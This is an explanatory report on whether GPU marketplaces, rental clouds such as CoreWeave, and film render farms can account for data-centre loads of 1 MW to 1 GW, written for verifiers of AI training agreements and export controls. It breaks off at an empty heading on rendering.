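# GPU rental, rendering and chatbot serving as explanations for large electricity loads

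## Why does a large electricity load at a computing site need an explanation?

GPU rental, film rendering and chatbot serving are commercial services that run on large banks of specialised chips in data centres. Developers train large AI models on many of the same chips. A site that draws tens or hundreds of megawatts may be doing any of these things, or several at once, and outsiders cannot tell which from its power draw alone. The operator's account of the work is called the declared use, and an outside party that checks this account without relying on the operator's word is called a verifier. Verifiers use electricity data because power draw is one of the few facts about a computing site that outsiders can estimate without going in.

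### What the chips do, and why one building can do several jobs

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). The usual unit for counting them is the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in late 2022. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

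Training computes a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds, from large amounts of data. The accelerators split each batch of data among themselves, work out how the parameters should change, exchange their results over the interconnect (the fast network that lets them work on one job), update the parameters and start the next batch. Thousands of accelerators repeat this in step for weeks or months, which can make the site's power rise and fall about once a second, a rhythm known as the iteration cadence. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, and engineers also call it serving when the answers go to users. One chatbot question occupies a small group of accelerators for seconds, and different groups can answer different questions without exchanging anything with each other.

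The same accelerators can both train and deploy AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, defines an AI data centre by its specialised hardware and notes that companies may experiment on, train and deploy models there. The work at a site can also change, as it did at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States, Elon Musk's company xAI trained its models Grok 3 and Grok 4 there on at least 100,000 H100 GPUs. By June 2026, Epoch AI listed the site's owner as SpaceXAI, xAI's later name, and its user as Anthropic, a rival developer.

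Operators give their chips other work when a training run ends after some months, largely because the chips are too expensive to leave idle. EPRI gives the example of a campus of about 2 GW that Amazon and Anthropic are planning. It could support one very large training run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models or for inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary. An operator's truthful explanation of a site's load can therefore be out of date within months.

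### From megawatts to chips, and from chips to training

Four reference sizes span the sites in question: 1 MW, 10 MW, 100 MW and 1 GW. An H100 has a rated power of 700 W. Allow about 1.4 kW for each one, to include its share of the server around it and of the cooling, and 100 MW supports about 71,000 of them. At the 16-bit number format that developers long used for training, an H100 has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, so take 35%:

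- 71,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 4 million seconds, or about 47 days

A 100 MW site of H100s could thus perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that no model was trained with more than that until Grok 3, released in February 2025, and extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The allowance of 1.4 kW per H100 is probably a little low. EPRI uses about 1,500 W, and dividing Colossus's 150 MW by its 100,000 chips gives the same figure. By EPRI's rule of thumb, the server roughly doubles the power of the chip and the rest of the building adds another 10–30%, which makes 1.5 to 1.8 kW. At the upper end, 100 MW would support only about 55,000 H100s. The 35% utilization figure is more reliable, since EPRI gives 30–40% as typical of training runs, although the wider range of values in Epoch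 AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* runs from 17% to 55%. EPRI's ranges for power and utilization together give an answer of about six to ten weeks, and the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

Newer hardware shortens the time a good deal. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 linked GPUs of the generation after the H100. Epoch AI assumes that each rack draws 196 kW, including cooling and other overheads, has a peak speed of 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in an 8-bit format, and runs at 30% utilization. On those assumptions, 100 MW powers about 510 racks, or 36,700 GPUs, which reach 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. Much of the gain comes from the 8-bit format. At 16 bits the same racks would need about six weeks, and EPRI doubts that 8-bit training is fully twice as fast in practice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* nonetheless describes 8-bit numbers as the format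 of most frontier training runs.

The table carries both sums to all four sizes.

| Site | H100s at 1.4 kW | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (16-bit, 35%) | GB200-generation GPUs | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (8-bit, 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 710 | 13 years | 370 | 6 years |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 15 months | 3,700 | 7 months |
| 100 MW | 71,000 | 7 weeks | 36,700 | 3 weeks |
| 1 GW | 710,000 | 5 days | 367,000 | 2 days |

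Some of these cases can be settled from the site's power and hardware alone. Sevilla and colleagues, whose 2022 analysis EPRI cites, found that a run should not last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a run started later with better hardware and methods would overtake it. A 1 MW site cannot do 10²⁶ operations in any useful time, whatever its operator declares. A 10 MW site of H100s is borderline, and the same site with newer racks could do that many comfortably.

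The training times assume that every accelerator at a site works on a single run, which requires an interconnect that can support it. They describe what the site could do if the operator used it only for training. They also treat each site in isolation, but a modest site may be part of a larger run, since Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas.

### What the largest training runs draw

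In August 2025, EPRI estimated that frontier training runs drew about 100–150 MW each, with Grok 3 and Grok 4 at the top of that range. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW.

Published estimates have hardly moved since. In July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw*, whose latest observation is from August 2026, puts the record at over 100 MW. The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it appears, because Poleg takes his numbers from Epoch AI's database and Epoch AI also prepared the graphs in EPRI's paper. The pause in the record is also not good evidence of a pause in training, because developers rarely publish start dates or chip counts, and estimates trail the runs by months at least.

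Meanwhile, the sites have grown. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November 2026 at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. These figures for the sites are the power their computing equipment can draw. A site may use less at times, and may not devote all of it to one run. Meta has already trained its Muse Wonder models on the first stage of Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio for which it plans about 1 GW, according to *Meta Prometheus* from the German trade site Hardwareluxx. The 150 MW figure is best read as a minimum for the largest runs of 2026. EPRI projects 1–2 GW per run in 2028.

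Capable models can be trained with far smaller loads. EPRI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests, needed around 3 MW to train. A verifier concerned only with record-breaking runs can look mainly at sites of 100 MW and up, but one concerned with capable models in general also has to look at the 10 MW site.

### How outsiders learn a site's power

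Utilities are the most direct source, since a new load of this size is hard to miss on a local grid. xAI's cluster drew 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand, and grid operators announce large new loads in advance. But a utility only has data on the power it supplies. *Cái khó ló cái khôn*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, used state permit files and satellite images to report that Colossus 2 also takes power from eight gas turbines of up to 50 MW each across the state line in Mississippi.

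Permits provide some of the missing information about a site's electricity load. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and capacity of its generators. Operators often size them to carry the whole site at its peak. Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI sites.

Analysts can estimate a site's power from satellite images, because modern AI sites produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat each can remove. It then divides the total heat by an overhead factor to get the power of the computing equipment. Total power, which includes cooling and losses, is that figure times 1.2 for the largest cloud companies or 1.4 for others. Total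 power is also the figure to convert into a number of chips, because the allowance of 1.4 kW per H100 includes cooling.

Estimates based on cooling equipment can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But the estimates can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for its size, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. For Abilene, they had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and it routinely revises its figures. For example, its *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from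 184 to 170 MW in November 2026.

Analysts disagree about how useful satellite images are here. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from such images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that the images still support broad estimates of capacity and an independent check on company announcements. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, found inconsistencies between announcements and conditions on the ground. Both positions seem right for different questions, since an image can establish that a site is in the 100 MW class but not which chips are inside. Sites below 100 MW are also much easier to miss.

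Even knowing exactly how much power a site uses would not establish what the site is for. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a data centre it has analysed fully, or how much of it each user has, because AI companies rent from cloud companies under arrangements that are often secret. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that the energy company Envision is building a campus of up to 800 MW in Inner Mongolia for two unnamed internet companies.

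### Why anyone checks

Two kinds of rule give a verifier reason to ask what a large electricity load is for. The first, which exists mostly as a proposal, is an international agreement that would forbid training runs above a certain number of operations or require a licence for them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten ways to detect violations, because a site's energy use can be converted into a rough count of the operations it performed. The paper accepts that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that no undeclared use exists. The second task includes accounting for all the computing at known data centres,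 and the paper proposes using power meters to help check that the declared work adds up to roughly the amount the readings imply.

The other kind of rule is in force in the United States, which controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. The controls restrict harmless uses as well as the military uses they target. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could allow more trade without reducing security. Evasion of the controls is another reason for such checks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Renting complicates the controls because a customer can use a controlled chip without owning or importing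 it.

### How to weigh the evidence

A large electricity load is a reason to ask what a computing site does, but it does not show that the site trains frontier models. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 announced campus projects above 100 MW since early 2021, and plenty of that capacity will never train a frontier model. Epoch AI argues that frontier laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the industry in 2025. OpenAI and Google have reported allocating similar amounts of power to training and inference.

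What moves the judgement is a comparison. An observation counts against a declared use only if it is less likely under that use than under training. In the form that statisticians use:

odds of training after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation under training ÷ chance of the observation under the declared use)

Suppose an inspector finds thousands of H100s at a site whose operator declares GPU rental. A rental company would have them and so would a training cluster, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the finding changes almost nothing. Now suppose the site has also run near full load for three months. If 90 in 100 training sites and 60 in 100 honest rental sites would show that (the numbers are invented for illustration), the ratio is 1.5, and a verifier who began with a 20% suspicion of training should raise it to about 27%. That is a real increase, but not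 enough to justify accusing the operator. Comparing the two rates also keeps a verifier from treating every odd feature of a site as incriminating, and it lowers suspicion when a record would be common in a genuine service and rare at a training cluster.

The explanations for a large electricity load do not exclude each other. Rented chips can themselves be used for training: Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as relying on capacity rented from other companies, an estimated 1.9 GW of it at the end of 2025. A site may also serve real customers on some of its chips and train a model on the rest. If the operator of a 100 MW site of H100s can show genuine paying customers for 40 MW, the other 60 MW still supports about 43,000 accelerators, enough for 10²⁶ operations in eleven weeks. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*,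 calculated that the largest data centre of the time could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month, so one-twentieth of it could complete one a month. A verifier therefore has to establish how many of a site's megawatts the declared use accounts for, as well as whether the use is real.

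## How much power can GPU marketplaces and rental clouds account for?

An operator who declares GPU rental may mean either of two businesses. A GPU marketplace, such as Vast.ai or RunPod, is a platform that matches many owners of GPUs with people who rent them, often by the hour. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out its own large fleet of AI accelerators. CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, is among the best documented neoclouds because, as a publicly traded company, it has to publish accounts. A marketplace can account for about a megawatt in one building. A neocloud can account for hundreds of megawatts, but many of its customers rent chips to train models, so even a true declaration of GPU rental can leave open whether the site is used for training.

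### How marketplaces place jobs

Marketplaces call the owner of a machine a host. On Vast.ai, a host installs the platform's software, which tests the machine and reports the number and model of its GPUs and the speed of its internet connection. The host sets an hourly price and the last date the machine will be available, and the offer goes on a public list. A renter searches the list by model, price and reliability, picks a machine and names a container image, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. The machine downloads and starts the package. The renter then logs in over the internet, and the platform bills the renter and pays the host. A renter can pay the full price for a machine that nobody else can take away, or bid less for an interruptible rental, which stops when someone outbids them.

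RunPod works in a similar way but divides its supply into professional data centres and smaller hosts. It also offers a service that starts copies of a customer's program as requests arrive, which suits small AI applications.

In both cases a typical job runs on a single machine with one to eight GPUs. Machines from different hosts may be on different continents and can exchange data only over the public internet, which is far too slow for conventional large-scale training. Researchers have trained models over ordinary internet connections, but those models were much smaller than frontier ones. Marketplaces have also begun to sell small clusters of linked machines. Common uses are experiments, image generation, small-scale serving, and fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with extra data.

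### How large a marketplace site could be

Vast.ai and RunPod are private companies that do not publish audited fleet figures. Their advertising suggests fleets of thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs, spread across many hosts in many countries. If one platform had 20,000 GPUs and each needed the 1.4 kW allowed for an H100, the fleet would draw 28 MW. The real figure is probably lower, because many of the machines contain consumer gaming cards, and even a powerful one such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 is rated at 450 W.

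The table compares that fleet with a single building full of H100s at each of the four reference sizes.

| Site | Servers with eight H100s each | Size relative to a 20,000-GPU marketplace | Could it be one marketplace host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 90 | 4% | Yes, a large one |
| 10 MW | 890 | 36% | Unlikely |
| 100 MW | 8,900 | 3.6 times | No |
| 1 GW | 89,000 | 36 times | No |

A small business could plausibly host 90 servers in a rented hall. A host with 890 would supply more than a third of the platform, and a company with that much hardware would normally look for its own customers. The conclusion for larger sites does not depend much on the working figure for fleet size. If the fleet were five times as large, a 100 MW building would still hold about 70% of it, and the platform would hardly be a marketplace that pools many owners' machines.

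A verifier can also check such a claim against the public list of offers. An operator who declares a 10 MW marketplace site should have hundreds of similar servers on offer or out on rent, all in the same place. A large cloud company may well list some spare machines on a marketplace, but those listings explain only the power those machines use, not the rest of the building's load.

### How much power a neocloud uses

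CoreWeave's figures show how quickly a rental business can grow to need hundreds of megawatts. The table draws on CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and CoreWeave's third-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026). Active power is the capacity of the data centres in operation. Contracted power also includes capacity that CoreWeave has secured but not yet put to use.

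| Date | Data centres | Active power | Average per data centre | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 10 | about 70 MW | 7 MW | – |
| End of 2024 | 32 | about 360 MW | 11 MW | – |
| End of 2025 | 43 | over 850 MW | 20 MW | about 3.1 GW |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 50 | over 1 GW | about 20 MW | over 3.5 GW |
| End of September 2026 | – | over 1.7 GW | – | over 4.6 GW |

The company's total electricity use is at gigawatt scale, but its average data centre is closer to the 10 MW reference size than to the 100 MW one. A 20 MW site of H100s would take about eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a 20 MW site of newer GB200 racks would take about three and a half months.

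CoreWeave's sites vary widely around that average. The company describes smaller sites close to users, which suit inference because answers arrive faster, and larger ones for training, where distance matters less. It designs many of its facilities to grow from tens to hundreds of megawatts. Chief executive Michael Intrator said on the first-quarter call that no single data-centre provider delivered more than 17% of the company's active infrastructure, which was slightly more than 1 GW at the time. If each site had one provider, the largest is unlikely to have exceeded about 170 to 180 MW. A neocloud is therefore an ordinary explanation for a 100 MW site, but a 1 GW site would have been about as large as CoreWeave's entire active fleet in the spring of 2026.

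A verifier should count only a neocloud's active power, not its contracted power. Almost two-thirds of CoreWeave's contracted power was not yet in operation in September 2026, and an operator asked about the size of its business could honestly give the contracted figure. Active power is also a measure of capacity, so actual use will usually be lower.

CoreWeave is mostly a tenant in the buildings it uses. It secured all the capacity it added in the first quarter of 2026 through long-term leases, and it expected to open its first self-built site later in the year. It notes that some of its buildings may have several tenants and that it may not control the electrical equipment in them. The utility's meter at such a building may measure the combined load of several companies, and a declaration from one of them covers only its own halls. CoreWeave has also begun to offer a service called Omni,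 in which it runs its software on GPUs that a customer owns, in the customer's own data centre. Its presence in a building therefore does not prove that it is renting out the chips there.

Other neoclouds have leased all or much of a site to one customer, so a large rental site can have a single user. Nebius, a Dutch rival of CoreWeave, agreed in September 2025 to supply Microsoft with capacity from a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, in a contract worth $17.4 billion through 2031. In November 2025 IREN, an Australian company that began in bitcoin mining, agreed to rent Microsoft about 200 MW of computing capacity at its campus in Childress, Texas, for $9.7 billion over five years. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 is a similar arrangement, but without a specialised rental company.

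### Reserved, on-demand and idle capacity

The type of contract affects how much power a rental site draws on average. Most of CoreWeave's customers reserve capacity under take-or-pay contracts, so they pay for the agreed amount whether or not they use it. These contracts average about five years. The company also rents capacity on demand, and those customers pay for what they use. In early 2026 it added two intermediate options, Flex Reservations for customers whose needs peak at certain times, and spot pricing. Spot capacity is usually cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. Intrator said both were oversubscribed immediately.

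Reserved capacity tends to be busy. The customer has already paid, and CoreWeave works the expected cost of electricity into the contract price, so a customer saves little or nothing by leaving chips idle. On-demand capacity has gaps between customers, and customers who rent by the hour often leave a machine switched on while they write code or look at results. Unrented chips still draw some power, as do the cooling and network equipment around them.

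Rental companies define occupancy as the share of their fleet that customers have rented, whether or not the chips are busy. CoreWeave's executives describe theirs without giving a percentage. On the first-quarter call, they said the company was largely sold out for 2026. In August, chief executive Michael Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). In November, Gulf News reported him as saying that the company could sell all its capacity at once but preferred to hold some back (*CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026).

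Executives have an obvious interest in making demand sound strong, but rental prices support their claims. Gulf News reported that rental prices for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30–50% in a single quarter, and a company with many empty machines would have struggled to raise prices that much. An operator who claims in such a market that half of a rental site is idle for lack of customers needs a good explanation, though the same claim would be much easier to believe in a slump.

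New sites are an exception. In remarks reported by MarketBeat, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said that the company pays for the lease and the power while it installs and tests equipment, which takes one to two months on average, and that revenue usually begins by the third month. A new neocloud site can therefore use electricity for some weeks without any paying customers. A verifier would have reason to ask questions if the load were high and the site still had no customers after six months.

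A simple formula shows how these factors combine. Let *u* be the share of all chip-hours that are both rented and busy, which is occupancy multiplied by the share of rented time in which the chips are working. Let *i* be the draw of an idle chip and its surroundings as a share of their full draw. Then:

average power = full power × (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *i*)

The next table applies it to a 100 MW site, with *i* set at 30%. The other inputs are also invented for illustration.

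| Use of the site | Occupancy | Busy share of rented time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant, long training run | 100% | 90% | 93 MW |
| Reserved by tenants who serve their own users | 100% | 60% | 72 MW |
| On demand, strong market | 90% | 60% | 68 MW |
| On demand, weak market | 50% | 60% | 51 MW |
| Nothing rented | 0% | – | 30 MW |

A site that averages 93 MW does not look much like an on-demand rental business, so that average would cast some doubt on an operator's declaration that it runs one. An average in the middle of the range is much harder to interpret. The second row gives 72 MW for a site full of tenants serving users, but a site with two-thirds of its chips training and the rest idle would average the same. Those two-thirds would be about 47,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ operations in ten weeks. The average cannot distinguish the two cases, although variation in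 the load from second to second and hour to hour may help.

The formula also shows that occupancy alone is a poor guide to power use. Under these assumptions, a sold-out site could draw anywhere from 30 MW to 100 MW, depending on how tenants use their chips.

### Who rents the chips

CoreWeave's revenue comes from a few very large customers. When the company filed to go public, Fortune (2025) reported that two customers, the larger being Microsoft, had provided 77% of its 2024 revenue. *Primary documents*, a wiki that reproduces the customer table from CoreWeave's annual filing, gives Microsoft's share as 35% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. The wiki is a secondary source, but its 2024 figures for the two customers (62% and 15%) add up to Fortune's 77%.

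CoreWeave's active power averaged about 600 MW over 2025, taking the midpoint of its values at the start and end of the year. If each megawatt earned about the same from every customer, Microsoft's 67% share of revenue corresponds to about 400 MW, or 290,000 H100s, probably spread over many buildings. Large customers usually pay less per chip, which would make Microsoft's true share of the power higher. The estimate is only good to within a few tens of per cent, but it still shows that one neocloud tenant can use as much power as a frontier training site.

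CoreWeave's future revenue is less concentrated among a few customers than its past revenue. Its backlog, meaning signed business that it has not yet billed, was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025. No customer made up more than 35% of it, whereas the largest had made up 85% at the start of that year. By spring 2026, ten customers had each committed to spend at least $1 billion, and the backlog reached $132.5 billion that September.

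Some of these customers are not AI developers. Intrator told analysts that the trading firm Jane Street had added $6 billion of commitments in one quarter and that financial companies accounted for almost $10 billion of the backlog. Advaita Bio uses CoreWeave to analyse biological data. The list that CoreWeave published in November also includes the design company Canva and the self-driving company Wayve. A verifier who found customers like these at a site would have good evidence of a genuine rental business.

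But CoreWeave also counts nine of the ten leading model developers among its customers. In early 2026 it signed a deal with Anthropic to support the development and deployment of its Claude models, and it announced a further $21 billion agreement with Meta. Its annual report advertises software for large-scale training clusters and lists AI model training first among the uses of its cloud. When CoreWeave describes itself as a cloud, it therefore comes close to admitting that training takes place somewhere in its fleet, though not necessarily at any particular site.

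### How much of the work is inference

CoreWeave's one public estimate of how its customers divide their computing came on the first-quarter call, when Intrator said that inference was now "materially in excess of 50%" of its compute. He said that customers switch between training and inference all the time, so the company does not necessarily know which computing serves which purpose and extrapolates from power draw instead.

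This is probably roughly right, since CoreWeave can see the power use of all its sites and the growth of AI services makes the direction plausible. But it is a weak measurement, because Intrator did not describe the method or give a margin of error, and he had a reason to favour a high number. He called inference "the monetization of AI" on the same call, and investors worried about AI spending want to hear that customers are earning money from the chips they rent.

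Even if the estimate is accurate, a lot of compute could still be going to training. If inference was 60% of the compute in a 1 GW fleet, the remaining 40% would draw 400 MW, several times as much as the largest known training runs. If inference was 75%, the remainder would still draw 250 MW. Some of the remainder would be scientific or financial computing and small experiments. The estimate also covers the whole fleet, so one site could do only inference while another does only training.

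Intrator's answer suggests that an honest neocloud may not know for certain what its chips are doing, so an operator's admission that it doesn't know is not grounds for suspicion. But CoreWeave offers its customers software that monitors GPUs, networks and storage in real time and keeps an audit history. Verifiers could learn more about a workload from such records than from the total power draw, if the customer and the company agreed to share them.

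The age of a site's chips is only weak evidence of whether it is training models or serving users. Intrator described a common pattern in which customers buy the newest generation for training and move it to inference when the next one arrives, so a site full of older chips would be more likely to be serving users. But Gerut reports that CoreWeave's executives see inference as the way to get the most value from its chips in general, and the newest ones are not reserved for training. When CoreWeave described its first production work on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, for the software company Cognition, it gave the speed in tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), as companies usually do for inference.

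### What a neocloud declaration proves

An operator that shows it runs a genuine neocloud has explained why it owns so many accelerators and uses so much electricity, but not what its tenants do. The previous section's method of comparing chances gives a rough estimate of how much this evidence should change a verifier's suspicion of training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 in 100 sites with a very large training run are rental clouds, against 40 in 100 comparable sites without one. Confirming that a site is a rental cloud then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which should raise a 20% suspicion of training to about 24%. The true ratio could be above or below one, but it is unlikely to be far from one while frontier developers rent so much of their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was renting more than twice CoreWeave's active power at the end of 2025.

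Information about the tenants is far more useful. Suppose the verifier learns that the site's largest tenant holds only 2 MW, which would be true of 1 in 100 sites with a very large run and 20 in 100 sites without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, so the same 20% suspicion falls to about 1%.

A training run is limited by the capacity its tenant controls. If ten tenants share a 100 MW site of H100s equally, each has the equivalent of a 10 MW site, which is borderline for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If a hundred tenants share it equally, the site is no more of a problem than a hundred separate 1 MW sites. With only one or two tenants, it is a potential frontier training site however its operator describes itself, since a tenant with half of the chips could finish such a run in 13 weeks. Real sites will rarely divide so evenly, and a tenant with 67% of the capacity, the same as Microsoft's share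 of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, would need ten weeks.

A verifier therefore has to ask how many accelerators the largest tenant has, whether they share one interconnect, and how long the tenant keeps them. A cluster of 30,000 linked GPUs reserved for several years can support a frontier training run, but 30,000 GPUs rented on demand in groups of eight, to different customers for a few hours each, cannot support a conventional frontier run. The operator can answer these questions from its contracts and network plans without looking at any customer's data.

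The answers can be misleading if customers that appear separate belong to one owner, or if one customer rents modest clusters at several sites. CoreWeave connects its data centres with its own network, which it advertises for training as well as inference, so figures for one building can understate a customer's total capacity. It is therefore better to count a tenant's capacity across all of the provider's sites.

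The other difficulty is that the tenant may not be the user. Microsoft, for example, can pass on rented capacity to its own cloud customers. A single building could then have a landlord who leases out the halls, a neocloud that owns the chips, a larger cloud company that rents them, and an AI developer that runs the jobs. Each of the first three could truthfully declare that it only rents out capacity. A verifier who checked only the neocloud's customer list would find the larger cloud company but not learn who is using the chips.

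## Could film and visual-effects rendering need this much power?

Rendering is an easier explanation to test than GPU rental because it produces a countable number of images for films the public can watch. The best-documented render farms, the groups of computers that calculate these images, probably drew between 1 and 5 MW at their busiest. Rendering is therefore an ordinary explanation for a 1 MW site, but it would be doubtful at 10 MW and very hard to believe at 100 MW.

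### How a computer renders a frame

A film is made of still images called frames, usually 24 for each second. Artists first build a scene, a set of files describing the objects, their surfaces, the lights and the camera's position. A program called a renderer then turns the scene into an image. For each pixel, it sends many rays out from the camera, finds which object each ray hits, calculates how much light reaches that point, and often follows the ray onward as it bounces. The pixel's colour is the average over its rays. Too few rays leave the image grainy, so a clean frame takes a lot of computing.

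More complex scenes also take more work to render. AIwire (2018) reports that for Pixar's *Coco* (2017), the renderer had to calculate how each of 7 million lights in one city affected a scene that could contain tens of millions of objects.

Rendering a frame does not require the finished image of the previous one. Each machine can read the files for its frame from shared storage, render the image and write it back without communicating with machines working on other frames. A farm of 1,000 machines can therefore render 1,000 frames at once. If a machine breaks down, it delays only its own frame, whereas one slow machine in synchronized training can hold up all the others.

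Simulations of fire, water and cloth are a partial exception. Each step of a simulated flame starts from the previous step, and the studio must finish the simulation before it renders the shot. Wētā FX, the New Zealand effects studio for the *Avatar* films, still ran many of its fire simulations for *Avatar: Fire and Ash* (2025) on single machines with a lot of memory. According to befores & afters' *Powering a VFX Oscar winner* (2026), an article sponsored by the chip company AMD, the studio linked several machines mainly for the largest events, such as a fire tornado 300 metres across or tall.

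Many studios have rendered mostly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server, partly because of memory. The renderer needs quick access to the whole scene, and a server can hold several hundred gigabytes, while an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card holds 24 GB. CPUs also work well when rays scatter in different directions and need different calculations, and the large studios have decades of software written for CPUs.

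GPUs are much faster when the scene fits in their memory, and many commercial farms use them. Nguyen (2026), writing for the commercial farm iRender, reports that one RTX 4090 rendered a test image of an interior in about 45 seconds and eight took 8 seconds.

The choice between CPUs and accelerators matters to a verifier because CPUs do far less AI-training arithmetic per watt. A hall full of CPU servers is therefore good evidence against training, whether or not the operator is rendering films.

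### How large real render farms are

Pixar's render farm has grown with almost every film. It had just under 300 computers for *Toy Story* in 1995, according to Looper. Fortune (2015) reported about 3,000 processors for *The Incredibles* and *Cars* in the mid-2000s and about 20,000 for *Monsters University* and *Inside Out*. Fortune was probably counting cores, the independent calculating units inside a processor, because No Film School's *What We Can Learn from Pixar's 24,000-Core Supercomputer* quotes a description of the farm as 2,000 machines with 24,000 cores. *Elemental* (2023) used 153,000 cores, according to CRN's *Pixar’s ‘Elemental’ Film Required Over 150,000 AMD CPU Cores, Exec Says*, or about 1,600 chips if each had 96 cores.

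Wētā's farm for the first *Avatar* (2009) had more than 4,300 servers with nearly 35,000 cores, according to Scientific American's *Reality Bytes*. For *Avatar: The Way of Water* (2022), the studio also rented computers from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. TVBEurope reports that this capacity reached more than a million virtual CPUs. Most server cores can run two threads (streams of instructions) at once, and a virtual CPU is usually one thread.

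These accounts do not include power figures, so the last column of the table is an estimate. It assumes each older machine uses 500 W, including cooling. AMD's 96-core chips of *Elemental*'s generation had a rated power of 360 W, or just under 4 W per core. Memory, the rest of the server and cooling bring that to about 6 W per core, or 3 W per thread.

| Film | Documented size | Estimated power |
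|---|---|---|
| *Toy Story* (Pixar, 1995) | just under 300 computers | under 0.2 MW |
| *Avatar* (Wētā, 2009) | over 4,300 servers | 2 MW |
| *Monsters University* (Pixar, 2013) | 2,000 machines | 1 MW |
| *The Way of Water* (Wētā, 2022), cloud peak | over 1 million virtual CPUs | 3 MW |
| *Elemental* (Pixar, 2023) | 153,000 cores | 0.9 MW |

The estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, and older chips in Amazon's data centres would put the 2022 peak closer to 5 MW. Even then, all the estimates would be well below the 10 MW reference size. Pixar's core count grew about sixfold between *Monsters University* and *Elemental*, but its power use seems to have barely changed because each new core uses much less electricity.

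Wētā is also a good guide to how large a render farm the industry can support. AWS describes Wētā's data centre as one of the largest in the business, and the supplier Rittal's *Weta Digital* gives its floor area as 10,000 square feet. Industrial Light & Magic, an American studio, competes for the same kind of work, so its farm is unlikely to be many times larger.

Commercial farms render for smaller studios, architects and advertisers. iRender's largest servers hold eight RTX 4090 cards. If each card needs about 900 W, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, a 1 MW farm would have about 140 such servers and a 100 MW farm about 14,000. The Render Network is in effect a GPU marketplace for rendering jobs, so it could hardly explain 100 MW in one building.

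### How many films would a 100 MW site have to render?

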